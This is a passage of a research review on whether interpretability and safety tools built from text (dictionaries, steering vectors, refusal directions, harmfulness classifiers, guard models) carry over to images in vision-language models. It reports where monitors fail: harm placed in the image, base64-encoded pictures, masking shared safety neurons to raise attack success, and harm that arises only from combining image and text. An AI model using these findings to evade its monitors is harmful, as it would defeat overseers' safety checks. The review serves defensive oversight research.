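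$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer about the image. The added term takes the visual tokens $e^\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ in a chosen set $M$, reconstructs them with that layer's text dictionary, and penalises the error. The projector can reduce this penalty only by producing visual tokens that the text dictionary can reconstruct.

They applied the penalty to the first five layers. Penalising more layers improved the labels up to a point, but penalising every layer made them worse again near the end of the network. The five-layer version also stayed closest to the original model's accuracy.

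With this loss, visual tokens fitted the dictionary from the first layer in all three language models. That alone proves little, because training minimised the reconstruction error. The labels are better evidence because training did not use them. Kravets and colleagues used almost the same label test as Venhoff and colleagues, with a Gemini model as the judge. For Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2 as the image encoder, the share of images with a matching label roughly tripled on average across layers. The share was 0.63 on ordinary photographs and 0.58 on sketches, paintings and clip art, which the training data mostly lacked.

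This test is lenient because one correct label among the top three counts as a match. Even so, about a third of the images had no match.

The alignment in VISTA comes from training, so it is evidence that a projector can learn to translate images into a text dictionary's terms, not that image and text representations converge on their own. An overseer who controls the training of a vision-language model could use the method with a modest amount of compute. Training took 200 to 290 hours on A100 graphics processors. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on images instead would mean relabelling them, which Kravets and colleagues estimate would take about half a million language-model requests for Gemma-2-2B alone. An overseer who receives a finished model would have to replace its projector, and would then be studying a different model.

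The added loss may also lead the projector to discard visual details that the text dictionary can't express, because it penalises any part of a visual token that falls outside the dictionary. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, gives a rough idea of how much useful information the models lost.

| Language model | DINOv2, without and with the loss | CLIP, without and with the loss |
|---|---|---|
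| Gemma-2-2B | 43.5%, 42.1% | 43.0%, 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0%, 51.6% | 41.3%, 44.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.4%, 47.3% | 49.6%, 44.2% |

The loss slightly reduced the small Gemma model's accuracy and considerably improved Llama's. Kravets and colleagues suggest that it acts as a useful constraint in some larger models, but it doesn't in all of them, since Gemma-2-9B with CLIP dropped by more than five points. Questions about everyday photographs are also unlikely to reveal the loss of a rare detail that matters for safety.

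### Editing a picture with dictionary entries

A dictionary entry can have the right label without influencing what the model does. Kravets and colleagues tested for this influence by editing the model's representations of objects in 100 photographs. To remove a cat, they subtracted the dictionary's "cat" direction from the visual tokens for the patches inside the cat's bounding box. To replace an object, they added the direction for a different one. They made these edits in the first two or three layers of the language model, then asked it to describe the image.

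A language model scored each description 2 if the edit worked and the rest of the description matched the picture, 1 if the edit worked but the description contained invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. The table gives average scores without and with the added loss. For models trained with the loss, the localisation column shows how often the visual token that most strongly activated an object's entry lay inside the object's bounding box.

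| Image encoder | Language model | Localisation | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.93 | 0.22, 1.43 | 0.06, 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.00, 1.29 | 0.02, 1.56 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 0.22, 1.46 | 0.04, 1.49 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.10, 0.73 | 0.04, 1.08 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.27, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.91 |
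| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.18 |
| CLIP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.18 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 0.12, 0.36 | 0.03, 0.62 |

With DINOv2, the added loss took the method from almost never working to usually working in all three language models. But the scores without the loss probably understate what an ordinary projector allows, because the edits were made in the earliest layers, where ordinary visual tokens fit a text dictionary worst.

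With CLIP the loss helped little, and with Gemma-2-2B it made the scores worse. Kravets and colleagues blame poor localisation. In a CLIP-based model, the token that most strongly activates the "cat" entry may belong to a patch of background, so an edit inside the cat's bounding box misses it. Editing every token made the model invent unrelated scenes. This limits the practical value of the result, because many vision-language models, including LLaVA, use contrastive encoders like CLIP.

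The choice of encoder also complicates the paper's main comparison. VISTA with DINOv2 scored 35% higher on removal and 47% higher on replacement than the best dictionaries trained on images, but those dictionaries were built for CLIP. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, VISTA scored 0.40 on removal and 0.18 on replacement, against 1.06 and 0.99 for the image dictionaries, so some of the advantage must come from DINOv2.

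Successful edits often had side effects. In the model with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, Kravets and colleagues found that 47 edits to remove objects worked cleanly, 49 worked but came with invented details, and 4 failed. After one edit removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. Replacing objects worked better, perhaps because it gives the model something definite to describe.

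They also tried more abstract entries. After they added a "danger" direction to the patches showing a dog, the model no longer described the dog as safe to approach. This is closer to what an overseer cares about, but it is a single example, and making a model call a dog dangerous is much easier than detecting which dogs are dangerous.

### Shared features by depth

If image and text representations converge only in later layers, a text tool should work best there. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this in LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA. LLaVA-NeXT's developers had also fine-tuned the language model on images, so an existing text dictionary might no longer apply. Rajaram and colleagues trained new dictionaries on a mixture of text and image tokens, at five layers from the 8th to the 24th.

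People then inspected a sample of entries. For each one, they described what the activating texts had in common and, separately, what the activating images had in common. An entry counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal entries grew with depth, though the two modalities remained largely separate. Since these dictionaries were trained on both modalities, the result is evidence about the model's representations, not about how well a text-trained dictionary would transfer.

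The later layers have a serious drawback for oversight. Rajaram and colleagues set all the visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on how coherent they were. By then the model had apparently copied what it needed into the text positions. (Coherence is an imperfect measure, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would also count as coherent.)

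The visual tokens may therefore start to resemble text only after the model has stopped using them. But the late resemblance was found in Gemma, and the early transfer of image information to text positions was found in LLaVA-NeXT, so researchers would need to measure both in the same model. If the pattern holds, a text tool used in a later layer should probably be applied to the text positions rather than the visual tokens.

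In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) also found overlapping features in LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model. When they asked it to define a concept, such as a clock, and then to describe a picture of one, many of the same dictionary entries were active. But for the picture, they took the entries from LLaVA's written response. If the response mentioned a clock, some overlap with a definition of clocks would be expected even if the visual tokens had nothing in common with text. Olson and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

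### Steering with vectors from the text backbone

Most vision-language models started out as ordinary language models, called their backbones. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a steering vector from the backbone still works after developers train the backbone to take images.

They wrote sentences containing words for a concept, such as spatial relations, and ran them through the text-only backbone. Their most successful vector, which they call the mean shift, is the average representation of the concept words minus that of the other words in the same sentences. They also built vectors from sparse autoencoders and linear probes. They then added each vector to the vision-language model while it answered questions about images.

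The table shows accuracy on spatial relations when different sets of tokens are steered with the mean-shift vector. The last column shows accuracy with a written instruction instead of a vector.

| Model | Unsteered | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
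| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 77.3% |

The largest gain was 7.3 percentage points, in both the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, while the largest model gained 4.0. Counting improved less, by at most 3.3 points in the 3-billion model, 2.7 in the 8-billion model and 1.3 in the largest. Each test had only 150 questions, so a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers.

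These gains are weaker evidence of transfer to images than the paper's title suggests. In PaliGemma2-3B, steering the words of the question raised accuracy by the full 7.3 points, while steering only the image tokens raised it by 2.7. In PaliGemma2-10B, steering only the image tokens slightly lowered accuracy. Gan and colleagues also used several hundred labelled questions about images to choose each vector's layer and strength, so the method needed image data even though the vectors came from text.

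The settings carried over to other image collections. With the same layer and strength, the mean-shift vectors improved accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on five further tests. For these tests, Gan and colleagues again used a few labelled images to decide whether to steer text tokens, image tokens or both. The gains varied widely. On a counting test with simple rendered shapes, Idefics3-8B's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, while PaliGemma2-3B gained 14.7 points and PaliGemma2-10B gained 9.8. On one of the spatial tests, the accuracy of the two PaliGemma2 models hardly changed.

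It is also unclear how much the vector's meaning matters. A vector built from attribute words also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that the vector helps the model identify the relevant objects, but it might instead affect how the model handles the question more generally.

A small experiment with colours tests image tokens more directly. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added the "red" direction from its backbone's text dictionary to the image tokens. As they increased the strength, the model's top answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate orange answer suggests that the vector shifted the model's representation of the colour and didn't just force it to output the word "red".

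Rajaram and colleagues got the opposite result in LLaVA-NeXT. They tried to turn one kind of object into another by adding the difference between the vectors for the two names to the visual tokens. This worked no better than adding a random vector, whether they took the names' vectors from the model's output layer or from the layer they were steering. But vectors computed from images of the two objects worked well. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, the model described a picnic and kept the outdoor setting.

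Several differences might explain the conflict. The two groups used different models, and changing a colour is a smaller edit than changing an object. Rajaram and colleagues also took their vectors from short class names, while a dictionary direction draws on many uses of a word. They point to timing, because text-like features appear in the visual tokens only after the model has largely finished using them.

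### The Jacobian lens and a fitted rotation

Murphy and Brostow started from the models' outputs. They asked which change inside each model would make it more likely to output "elephant", and whether the change found for one model could be transferred to another. They did not assume that the word "elephant" and a picture of an elephant produce similar vectors.

They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced in 2026 for Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each coordinate of the final layer changes when a coordinate of an earlier layer changes slightly. These sensitivities depend on the input, so the lens averages them over many passages:

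$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $h_{L,p'}$ is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position. The output layer scores each word $t$ using that word's vector $u_t$. Multiplying $u_t$ by $J_\ell^\top$ gives $v_t$, the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises the word's score fastest on average.

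Suppose the output for "dog" depends only on the first coordinate of the final vector. If raising the second coordinate of layer 12 by 1 raises that first coordinate by 3, and no other coordinate of layer 12 affects it, then the vector for "dog" at layer 12 is (0, 3). The lens is accurate only for small changes, and because it uses an average, it can be wrong for an unusual input.

Two models that share a vocabulary each have one such vector for every word, so each word gives a matched pair of vectors for fitting a rotation. Murphy and Brostow first tried this between language models from different families, fitting the rotation on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others.

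A good steering vector should have the right side effects as well as the right main effect. For instance, pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely. In late layers, the side effects of a rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of that map's correlation.

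Murphy and Brostow studied traits closer to an overseer's concerns. They computed vectors for seven personality traits from the replies of chat models, then carried them to other chat models with a rotation fitted only on single words. The rotation used ordinary representations rather than the Jacobian lens. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Both models in each pair worked on text, so the experiment doesn't test whether such traits would transfer to images.

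### Changing what Qwen3-VL reports

Murphy and Brostow carried vectors from four language models, three of them trained only on text, into the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. They traced Qwen3-VL's answers back through its language model and projector to the last layer of its image encoder, which gave every word a direction in the space of the image patches. The method needs images to average over, but they can be unlabeled. They used 1,446 words to fit the rotation that carries the vectors across, and tested it on 12 kinds of object whose names they had left out.

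In the clearest test, the researchers placed two photographs of the same kind of object, such as dogs, side by side. They subtracted the language model's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the patches in one half of the image. When they asked Qwen3-VL-2B what was in each half, it named the new object only in the steered half in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL-2B's own vector, 90% with a real photograph of the new object in that half, and 0% with a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

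They also asked questions that avoided the object's name, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. When the two objects had different correct answers, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time. The unsteered model did so 6% of the time, and mentioning the new object in the prompt raised this to only 17–21%. So the vector affected more than which name the model gave.

However, part of the effect didn't depend on the picture. Adding the same kind of "elephant minus dog" vector to a plain grey image still led Qwen3-VL to name the new object on 26% of tests.

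On whole images, the rotation succeeded on 87% of tests and the model's own vector on 99%. Rotated GloVe vectors, which record only how words occur together in text, reached 51%. The Jacobian vectors reached 74% when Murphy and Brostow reduced them to GloVe's number of dimensions. Word statistics therefore provide much of the information needed to tell the objects apart, and the language model's internal structure adds to it.

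Ordinary representations transferred less well than the Jacobian vectors. With the same 512 words for fitting, a rotation between the two models' average representations succeeded on 41% of tests, compared with 80% for the Jacobian vectors. Most of this difference came from cluttered photographs. Fitting both rotations on a smaller set of words, and using clean pictures of single objects for the representations, narrowed the gap to 47% for the representations and 58% for the Jacobian vectors.

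Murphy and Brostow also steered SDXL, an image generator. When they prompted it for a wardrobe and added the rotated vector for the difference between "wardrobe" and "fish", it drew a fish. Across 40 kinds of object, rotated vectors produced the intended object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors. But they added the vectors to the output of SDXL's text encoders, so this is transfer between text representations.

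### Image classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, so its training may have created the match. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 numbered classes. They traced each class score back through the network, matched the classes to words by name, and fitted a rotation on some of these pairs.

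Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of an image classifier and a language model. A rotated word vector raised the intended class's score by 3.1 relative to the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 20. The classifier's own vector raised the score by 13.5, so the rotated vector had 23% of its effect. The figure for transfer from classifier to language model was 20%. Both percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so the gap in odds is much larger: the classifier's own vector increased the odds tens of thousands of times more than the rotated vector did.

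About two thirds of the increase also went to related classes, those that share a parent category in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. A vector for one breed of dog, for example, mostly makes the classifier favour dogs. After Murphy and Brostow subtracted the shared part, the intended class came out ahead of the related classes on 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The studies of nearest neighbours also found strong agreement on broad categories and weak agreement on finer distinctions. A rotated vector for "rifle" might reliably indicate a weapon but only sometimes a rifle.

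The Jacobian lens had no clear advantage here. Rotated averages of ordinary representations had 26% and 44% of the effect of the receiving model's own averages.

These classifiers never received text, but people chose their classes, and ImageNet's categories come from WordNet. The labels therefore divide the visual world much as English nouns do. Self-supervised encoders are trained without such labels, which fits the earlier finding that the DINO models' output directions match language models poorly. Murphy and Brostow conclude that this kind of match requires a model trained all the way through to a meaningful output.

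Results from contrastive encoders fit that conclusion. In CLIP and the similar model SigLIP2, nearly all of the apparent match came from the text encoder. Murphy and Brostow read both trained and random-weight image encoders through a trained text encoder, and found that the random ones matched each other about as well as the trained ones did.

V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video encoder, matched supervised video models as well as they matched each other when it was traced back through a classifier with several layers. Its developers had trained that classifier on videos labelled by action, leaving the encoder unchanged. The DINO models had only a single linear layer on top, so their failure may partly reflect the simpler classifier. Murphy and Brostow didn't compare V-JEPA 2 with language models, so a self-supervised encoder with a better classifier might match them too.

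### Transfer and model size

If convergence makes these tools transferable, larger models should make transfer easier. Murphy and Brostow compared models of different sizes in several experiments.

| Comparison | Sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with each other, CKA of Jacobian vectors | 160 million to 32 billion | Rises by 0.05 per tenfold increase in size, mostly below about 1 billion |
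| Language models with each other, shared neighbours | 160 million to 32 billion | Rises by 0.07 per tenfold increase |
| Steering one language model with another's rotated vectors | About 1 to 13 billion | Target word comes first on 97–99.5% of tests in every size group |
| Steering image classifiers from language models | 160 million to 32 billion | Class score rises by 3.4–4.0 whatever the language model's size |
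| Steering Qwen3-VL from language models | Receivers of 2, 4 and 8 billion | New object named on 84%, 77% and 77% of tests |
| Steering SDXL from language models | 7 to 32 billion | Intended object drawn in 51–57% of images |
| DINO encoders with language models, shared neighbours of Jacobian vectors | Small to 7 billion | Falls by 0.02 per tenfold increase |

The main text attributes the three Qwen3-VL figures to rotations, but the supplement's detailed description of the experiment reports them for a general linear map. Murphy and Brostow tested the rotation only on the smallest Qwen3-VL, where it reached 87%. The results for image classifiers also come from a linear map.

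CKA mostly stops growing at model sizes well below those people now use, but the neighbour score rose with size in all five families. Neither increase led to better transfer to images. Small language models steered image classifiers about as well as large ones, and the two larger Qwen3-VL models were harder to steer than the smallest. Three receivers are too few to establish a trend, and the drop may partly reflect that larger models are harder to steer in general. The simple baseline, which used only the output layer's word vectors, fell by the same amount, from 78% on the smallest model to 71% on both larger ones, so the Jacobian vectors kept an advantage of about six points at every size.

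## Safety monitors carried from text to images

A monitor has to make a decision about every input, so it needs more than a direction that works on average over many pictures. Researchers call several monitors "modality-agnostic" or "universal", but monitors described this way can differ greatly in their training data. A monitor fitted on labelled images may work well without being evidence of transfer from text. To learn whether an overseer could do without labelled images, researchers have to fit a monitor whose harmful training examples are all text, then test it on pictures.

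### A classifier at the layer where images and captions agree

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a harmfulness classifier on the internal representations of Molmo-7B, a vision-language model. They first looked for the layer at which images and captions agree most. They took the images from a set of 517 questions about pictures, had Molmo write captions for them, and averaged the model's vectors over the tokens of each image and each caption. If $u_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $c_i$ the vector for its caption, their score for a layer is

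$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\cos(u_i,c_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(u_i,c_j).$$

The score is the average similarity of matched pairs minus that of mismatched pairs. The subtraction matters because vectors inside a model often point in broadly similar directions, even when the pairs are mismatched. If matched pairs average 0.80 and mismatched pairs 0.75, the score is only 0.05. In Molmo-7B, the score peaked at layer 22 of 28.

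A high score doesn't guarantee that a text classifier would work on images at that layer. An offset shared by all image vectors changes both averages by about the same amount, so it nearly cancels out of $U$. But it can still push every image over the classifier's threshold.

Verma and colleagues avoided this problem by training on images. Their classifier, a small neural network, learned from 3,024 harmful pairs of an image and a question and 517 harmless ones. It reached 88.31% accuracy, averaged over eleven collections of harmful images and questions, but this figure doesn't measure transfer from text to images.

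This result is also weak evidence about false alarms, because Verma and colleagues describe the test collections as harmful only, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. The harmless training examples came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart. On the six collections of ordinary image-question pairs, their classifier scored 95.4%, and VLMGuard, another detector they trained on the same data, scored 88.7%. Much of the performance may therefore come from the training data. On pictures of disguised text, their classifier caught nearly everything in four collections but only 0.4% in the fifth, which used base64 encoding.

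This work properly tests transfer only between languages. A classifier trained on about half of 73 languages and ciphers was 81.9% accurate on the others, close to the 84.9% over all 73. On four text collections, the layer with the best agreement between languages gave 73.4% accuracy, while three other layers gave 59–68%. Verma and colleagues did not compare layers for images, so it is unclear how much the agreement between images and captions helped.

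A text probe can also fail on images because it generalizes poorly even within text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests learned superficial patterns and did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, although the models classified requests accurately when asked directly. A fair test of transfer to images should therefore include unfamiliar text as a control.

### Leaving images out of a guard model's training

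A guard model is a separate model that judges whether content is safe. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a guard model that shares its name with Verma and colleagues' classifier but is unrelated to it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 labelled examples of text, images, video and audio. For each input, the guard model outputs a verdict, any rules the input breaks, and an explanation.

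Zhu and colleagues then trained several versions, each without data from one modality. For each modality, the table compares results with and without that modality in training.

| Modality tested | F1, included | F1, left out | Accuracy, included | Accuracy, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | 85.1% | 80.0% |
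| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | 92.2% | 90.2% |

Leaving images out of training lowered F1 by only 1.5 points. But the model still trained on videos, which are sequences of images, so an overseer with only text examples can't expect the same result. The base model could also recognise some unsafe images before any safety training, averaging an F1 of 56.3 on the image collections.

The audio results hint that transfer is easiest when the input is written text in another form. One of the two audio collections consists of written prompts that a speech generator read aloud, and performance on it fell when training left out text. Text training might also help with screenshots of written requests, if the model can read them.

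A guard model that accepts images may be unable to judge whether they are safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, labelled every image safe when Zhu and colleagues gave it images without any text.

### Refusal directions from text alone

The cleanest test of text-to-image transfer comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They ran 100 malicious and 100 harmless written instructions through several vision-language models, and computed the refusal direction at the last position before the answer. With $\hat d$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they steered a representation $h$ by

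$$\bar h=h+\alpha\,\langle h,\hat d\rangle\,\hat d.$$

The steering amplifies any leaning $h$ already has along the text direction, pushing it further towards refusal if it points somewhat that way and towards acceptance if it points away.

Three models captioned safe and unsafe images while being steered, one layer at a time, with a direction computed only from text. In most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction carries information about images. But the models also refused many safe images. The worst case was layer 10 of Gemma 3, where steering raised the refusal rate on safe inputs from about 0.1% to 96.4%.

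The cause was a component, common to safe and unsafe images, that pointed strongly towards refusal. The steering therefore amplified refusal for both. This is the constant offset from the earlier worked example, now found in real models.

D'Incà and colleagues estimated the common component from images of random colours. They averaged the activations for these images and subtracted the average:

$$h_c=h-\mu_{\text{neutral}}.$$

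Unsafe images then moved towards the texts that the model refuses, and safe images towards those it accepts. Plain colours are a good choice because they contain nothing harmful or harmless, so their average doesn't depend on a particular mix of content. The repair also needed few images, since eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128.

Their full method adds three safeguards. It steers only if the re-centred activation points towards refusal, moves the activation no further than the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, and uses text examples and the coloured images to choose which layer to steer. When they steered every layer instead, accuracy on other tasks fell sharply, and Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused hardly any unsafe images.

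Each cell in the table gives three figures: without steering, with steering but no re-centring, and with the full method. MMMU-Pro tests general ability with difficult questions about images.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1%, 4.0%, 1.3% | 18.2%, 26.4%, 43.3% | 26.5%, 17.2%, 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1%, 99.2%, 7.3% | 0.2%, 97.1%, 68.1% | 34.8%, 30.1%, 34.8% |
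| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5%, 63.9%, 10.3% | 11.2%, 72.8%, 70.4% | 36.5%, 33.8%, 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1%, 14.8%, 2.2% | 14.2%, 97.9%, 78.5% | 39.3%, 39.3%, 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1%, 5.3%, 0.6% | 22.9%, 66.4%, 51.1% | 35.6%, 25.8%, 24.5% |

Re-centring made the biggest difference in Molmo2, which refused nearly everything without it. But in the two Qwen models, it reduced refusals of unsafe images by 15 to 19 points. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that the method generally preserves utility. That holds for four of the models, but Qwen3.5 lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro and nearly 13 on an easier version of the test.

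The method also raised refusal rates on harder inputs. They rose from 17–65% to 59–99.5% on attacks that pair a neutral question with a harmful picture, and from 5–29% to 12–88% on unsafe videos, with InternVL 3.5 at the bottom of both ranges. Steering raised LLaVA 1.5's refusal rate on unsafe images by 28 points, even though the model refused only a third of the malicious texts.

These results are good evidence that a safety direction derived from text can work on images inside one model, but weaker evidence that separately trained models converge. D'Incà and colleagues computed and selected their directions at the last position of the prompt, after text and image tokens had interacted through many layers. This fits Rajaram and colleagues' finding that image information moves into the text positions by the middle of the network.

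They also measured refusals rather than detections. An overseer could use the re-centred projection as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the projection is positive, but would need to know its false-alarm rate. The steered models refused up to 10% of safe images, and the false-alarm rate is probably higher, since a small push towards refusal may not cause a refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best directions for detection worked poorly for steering, so an overseer should test the two uses separately.

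One direction may not suit all inputs, even for steering. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) compared a single refusal vector with one adapted to each query in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Under steering at a middle layer, attacks succeeded 36.6% of the time with the single vector and 13.1% with the adapted one.

### Safety neurons that modalities share

If a model uses the same internal components to refuse harmful text and harmful images, disabling them should weaken safety for both. To test this, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, searched for safety neurons in two models that take text, images and audio. For each modality, they ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly they contribute to the layer's output on harmful requests. They kept the top 3% and removed any that also ranked highly on harmless requests. The neurons that remained for all three modalities formed the shared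 set.

Masking the shared neurons raised the average attack success rate from 29.1% to 45.2% in a Qwen model and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA, while hardly changing general ability. Masking the same number of random neurons raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

The shared neurons also account for most of the effect on images. On a collection of image attacks, masking all the safety neurons that Yu and colleagues found with images raised the attack success rate in Qwen from 29.7% to 59.1%, and masking only the shared ones raised it to 52.1%. The corresponding rates after masking in VITA were 51.4% and 50.5%.

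However, the image examples came with text, so some of the overlap may reflect neurons that respond to the words. The search also needed harmful examples from every modality. The results show that models have safety components shared across modalities, which could help a text monitor work on images, but they don't show that an overseer could find all of those components from text alone.

### When the same harm is in the picture

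Mechanisms shared by text and images are of little use if images fail to activate them. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm, but to 53.3% when the text was harmless and the danger appeared in the image.

In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL-8B failures examined, the answer gave no sign that the model had detected the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, the answer addressed the dangerous object but missed its significance. One answer correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice about changing its parts. A monitor that detects whether the model has recognised a weapon might catch such a case, but one that detects the model's inclination to refuse would probably miss it.

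Internal representations in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 support this distinction. Xiao and colleagues paired each unsafe image with two questions that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one harmlessly worded. In both models, the two versions lay close together along an axis for general meaning but far apart along the refusal axis. The models evidently represented similar content in both cases, but only the openly harmful wording moved them strongly towards refusal.

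They also found that, in the layers involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while image tokens with harmful content received 3.0% of the attention to images. This gap is hard to interpret, because an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, and a dangerous object may fill only a few of them.

To make a model refuse dangerous image-text pairs that it wrongly answers, Xiao and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between those pairs and harmful texts that the model refuses. They then trained this direction to affect dangerous inputs more than ordinary ones. The training used 300 dangerous image-text pairs and 217 ordinary ones, so the method isn't text-only, despite the word "transfer" in the paper's title.

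Qwen3-VL's unsafe responses fell from 34.1% to 1.5% on the benchmark that supplied the dangerous training pairs. SIUO, the benchmark introduced in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, is a fairer test, and there unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't just refusing more. But on another collection that pairs harmless questions with unsafe images, 64% of attacks still succeeded after the repair, down from 92%.

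Adding an image weakens safety in some models but not in others. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful prompts less often in multimodal form than as plain text, especially on medical topics. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found attack success rates of 31% with images and 35% with text alone across eight models. With images, the rate was lower for GPT-4o (9% against 30%) and higher for Qwen VL Plus (47% against 31%). In one of the paper's examples, the harmful request stays in the text and the image adds nothing dangerous. The location of the harmful information seems to matter more than the presence of an image.

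### Harm that exists only in the combination

Some inputs are harmful only when the image and text are combined. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "I want to fly" paired with a picture of a person on a rooftop. A text monitor and an image monitor could each classify their own half correctly and still miss the danger.

Adding their two scores together doesn't solve the problem in general. Take two texts, "he should stop taking this" and "he should keep taking this", and two pictures, one of the insulin a patient needs and one of contaminated pills. Stopping the insulin is harmful, and so is continuing with the contaminated pills. The other two combinations are good advice. Let the image scores be $a_1$ for the insulin and $a_2$ for the pills, the text scores $b_1$ for "stop" and $b_2$ for "keep", and the threshold $t$. The monitor needs

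$$a_1+b_1>t,\quad a_2+b_2>t,\quad a_1+b_2<t,\quad a_2+b_1<t.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2>2t$, and adding the last two gives $a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2<2t$, so no scores satisfy both. The same limit applies to any linear probe on separately encoded images and texts, such as concatenated CLIP embeddings, however well the two spaces match.

A probe in a later layer of a vision-language model doesn't have this limit, because attention has already combined the image and the text. But it can detect the harm only if the model has inferred what they mean together. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark that tests whether models do this.

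The benchmark was built from pairs of an image description and a caption that are harmless separately but harmful together. Images were generated from the descriptions, and the captions were overlaid on them. Each image was also given a harmless caption, making a second version that differs only in the words. After human review, the benchmark had 659 harmful and 971 harmless examples. One harmful example shows a device with banknotes coming out of it and the words "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting.

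When Saha and colleagues asked only for a verdict, six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3 on macro-F1, where guessing gives 50, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. Asking the models to describe the image and the text separately before judging them together raised the open models' scores by an average of 17.5 points but lowered GPT-5.5's by 3.4.

Saha and colleagues then had a language model grade the explanations against reference explanations. At least 87.5% described the image and the text adequately, but only 52–76% identified why the combination was harmful. The models also responded weakly to the change of caption, judging both versions of an image correctly in at most 35% of cases. So the models struggle mostly with combining the image and the text, and better matching between image and text representations would not fix that by itself.

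Training on labelled combinations raised the scores, but the improvement carried over poorly to other collections. The table gives macro-F1 for three detectors trained on MuPHI and tested on both new MuPHI examples and three collections of internet memes.

| Detector | MuPHI | Average on the meme collections |
|---|---|---|
| ProCap | 89.6 | 41.8 |
| RGCL | 90.2 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 91.6 | 59.6 |

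A language model wrote the harmless captions in MuPHI and was told to make them positive, so the high scores may come partly from detectors recognising that tone. The drop also shows that a detector trained on the right modalities can still fail on new material, much as text probes fail on new kinds of text.

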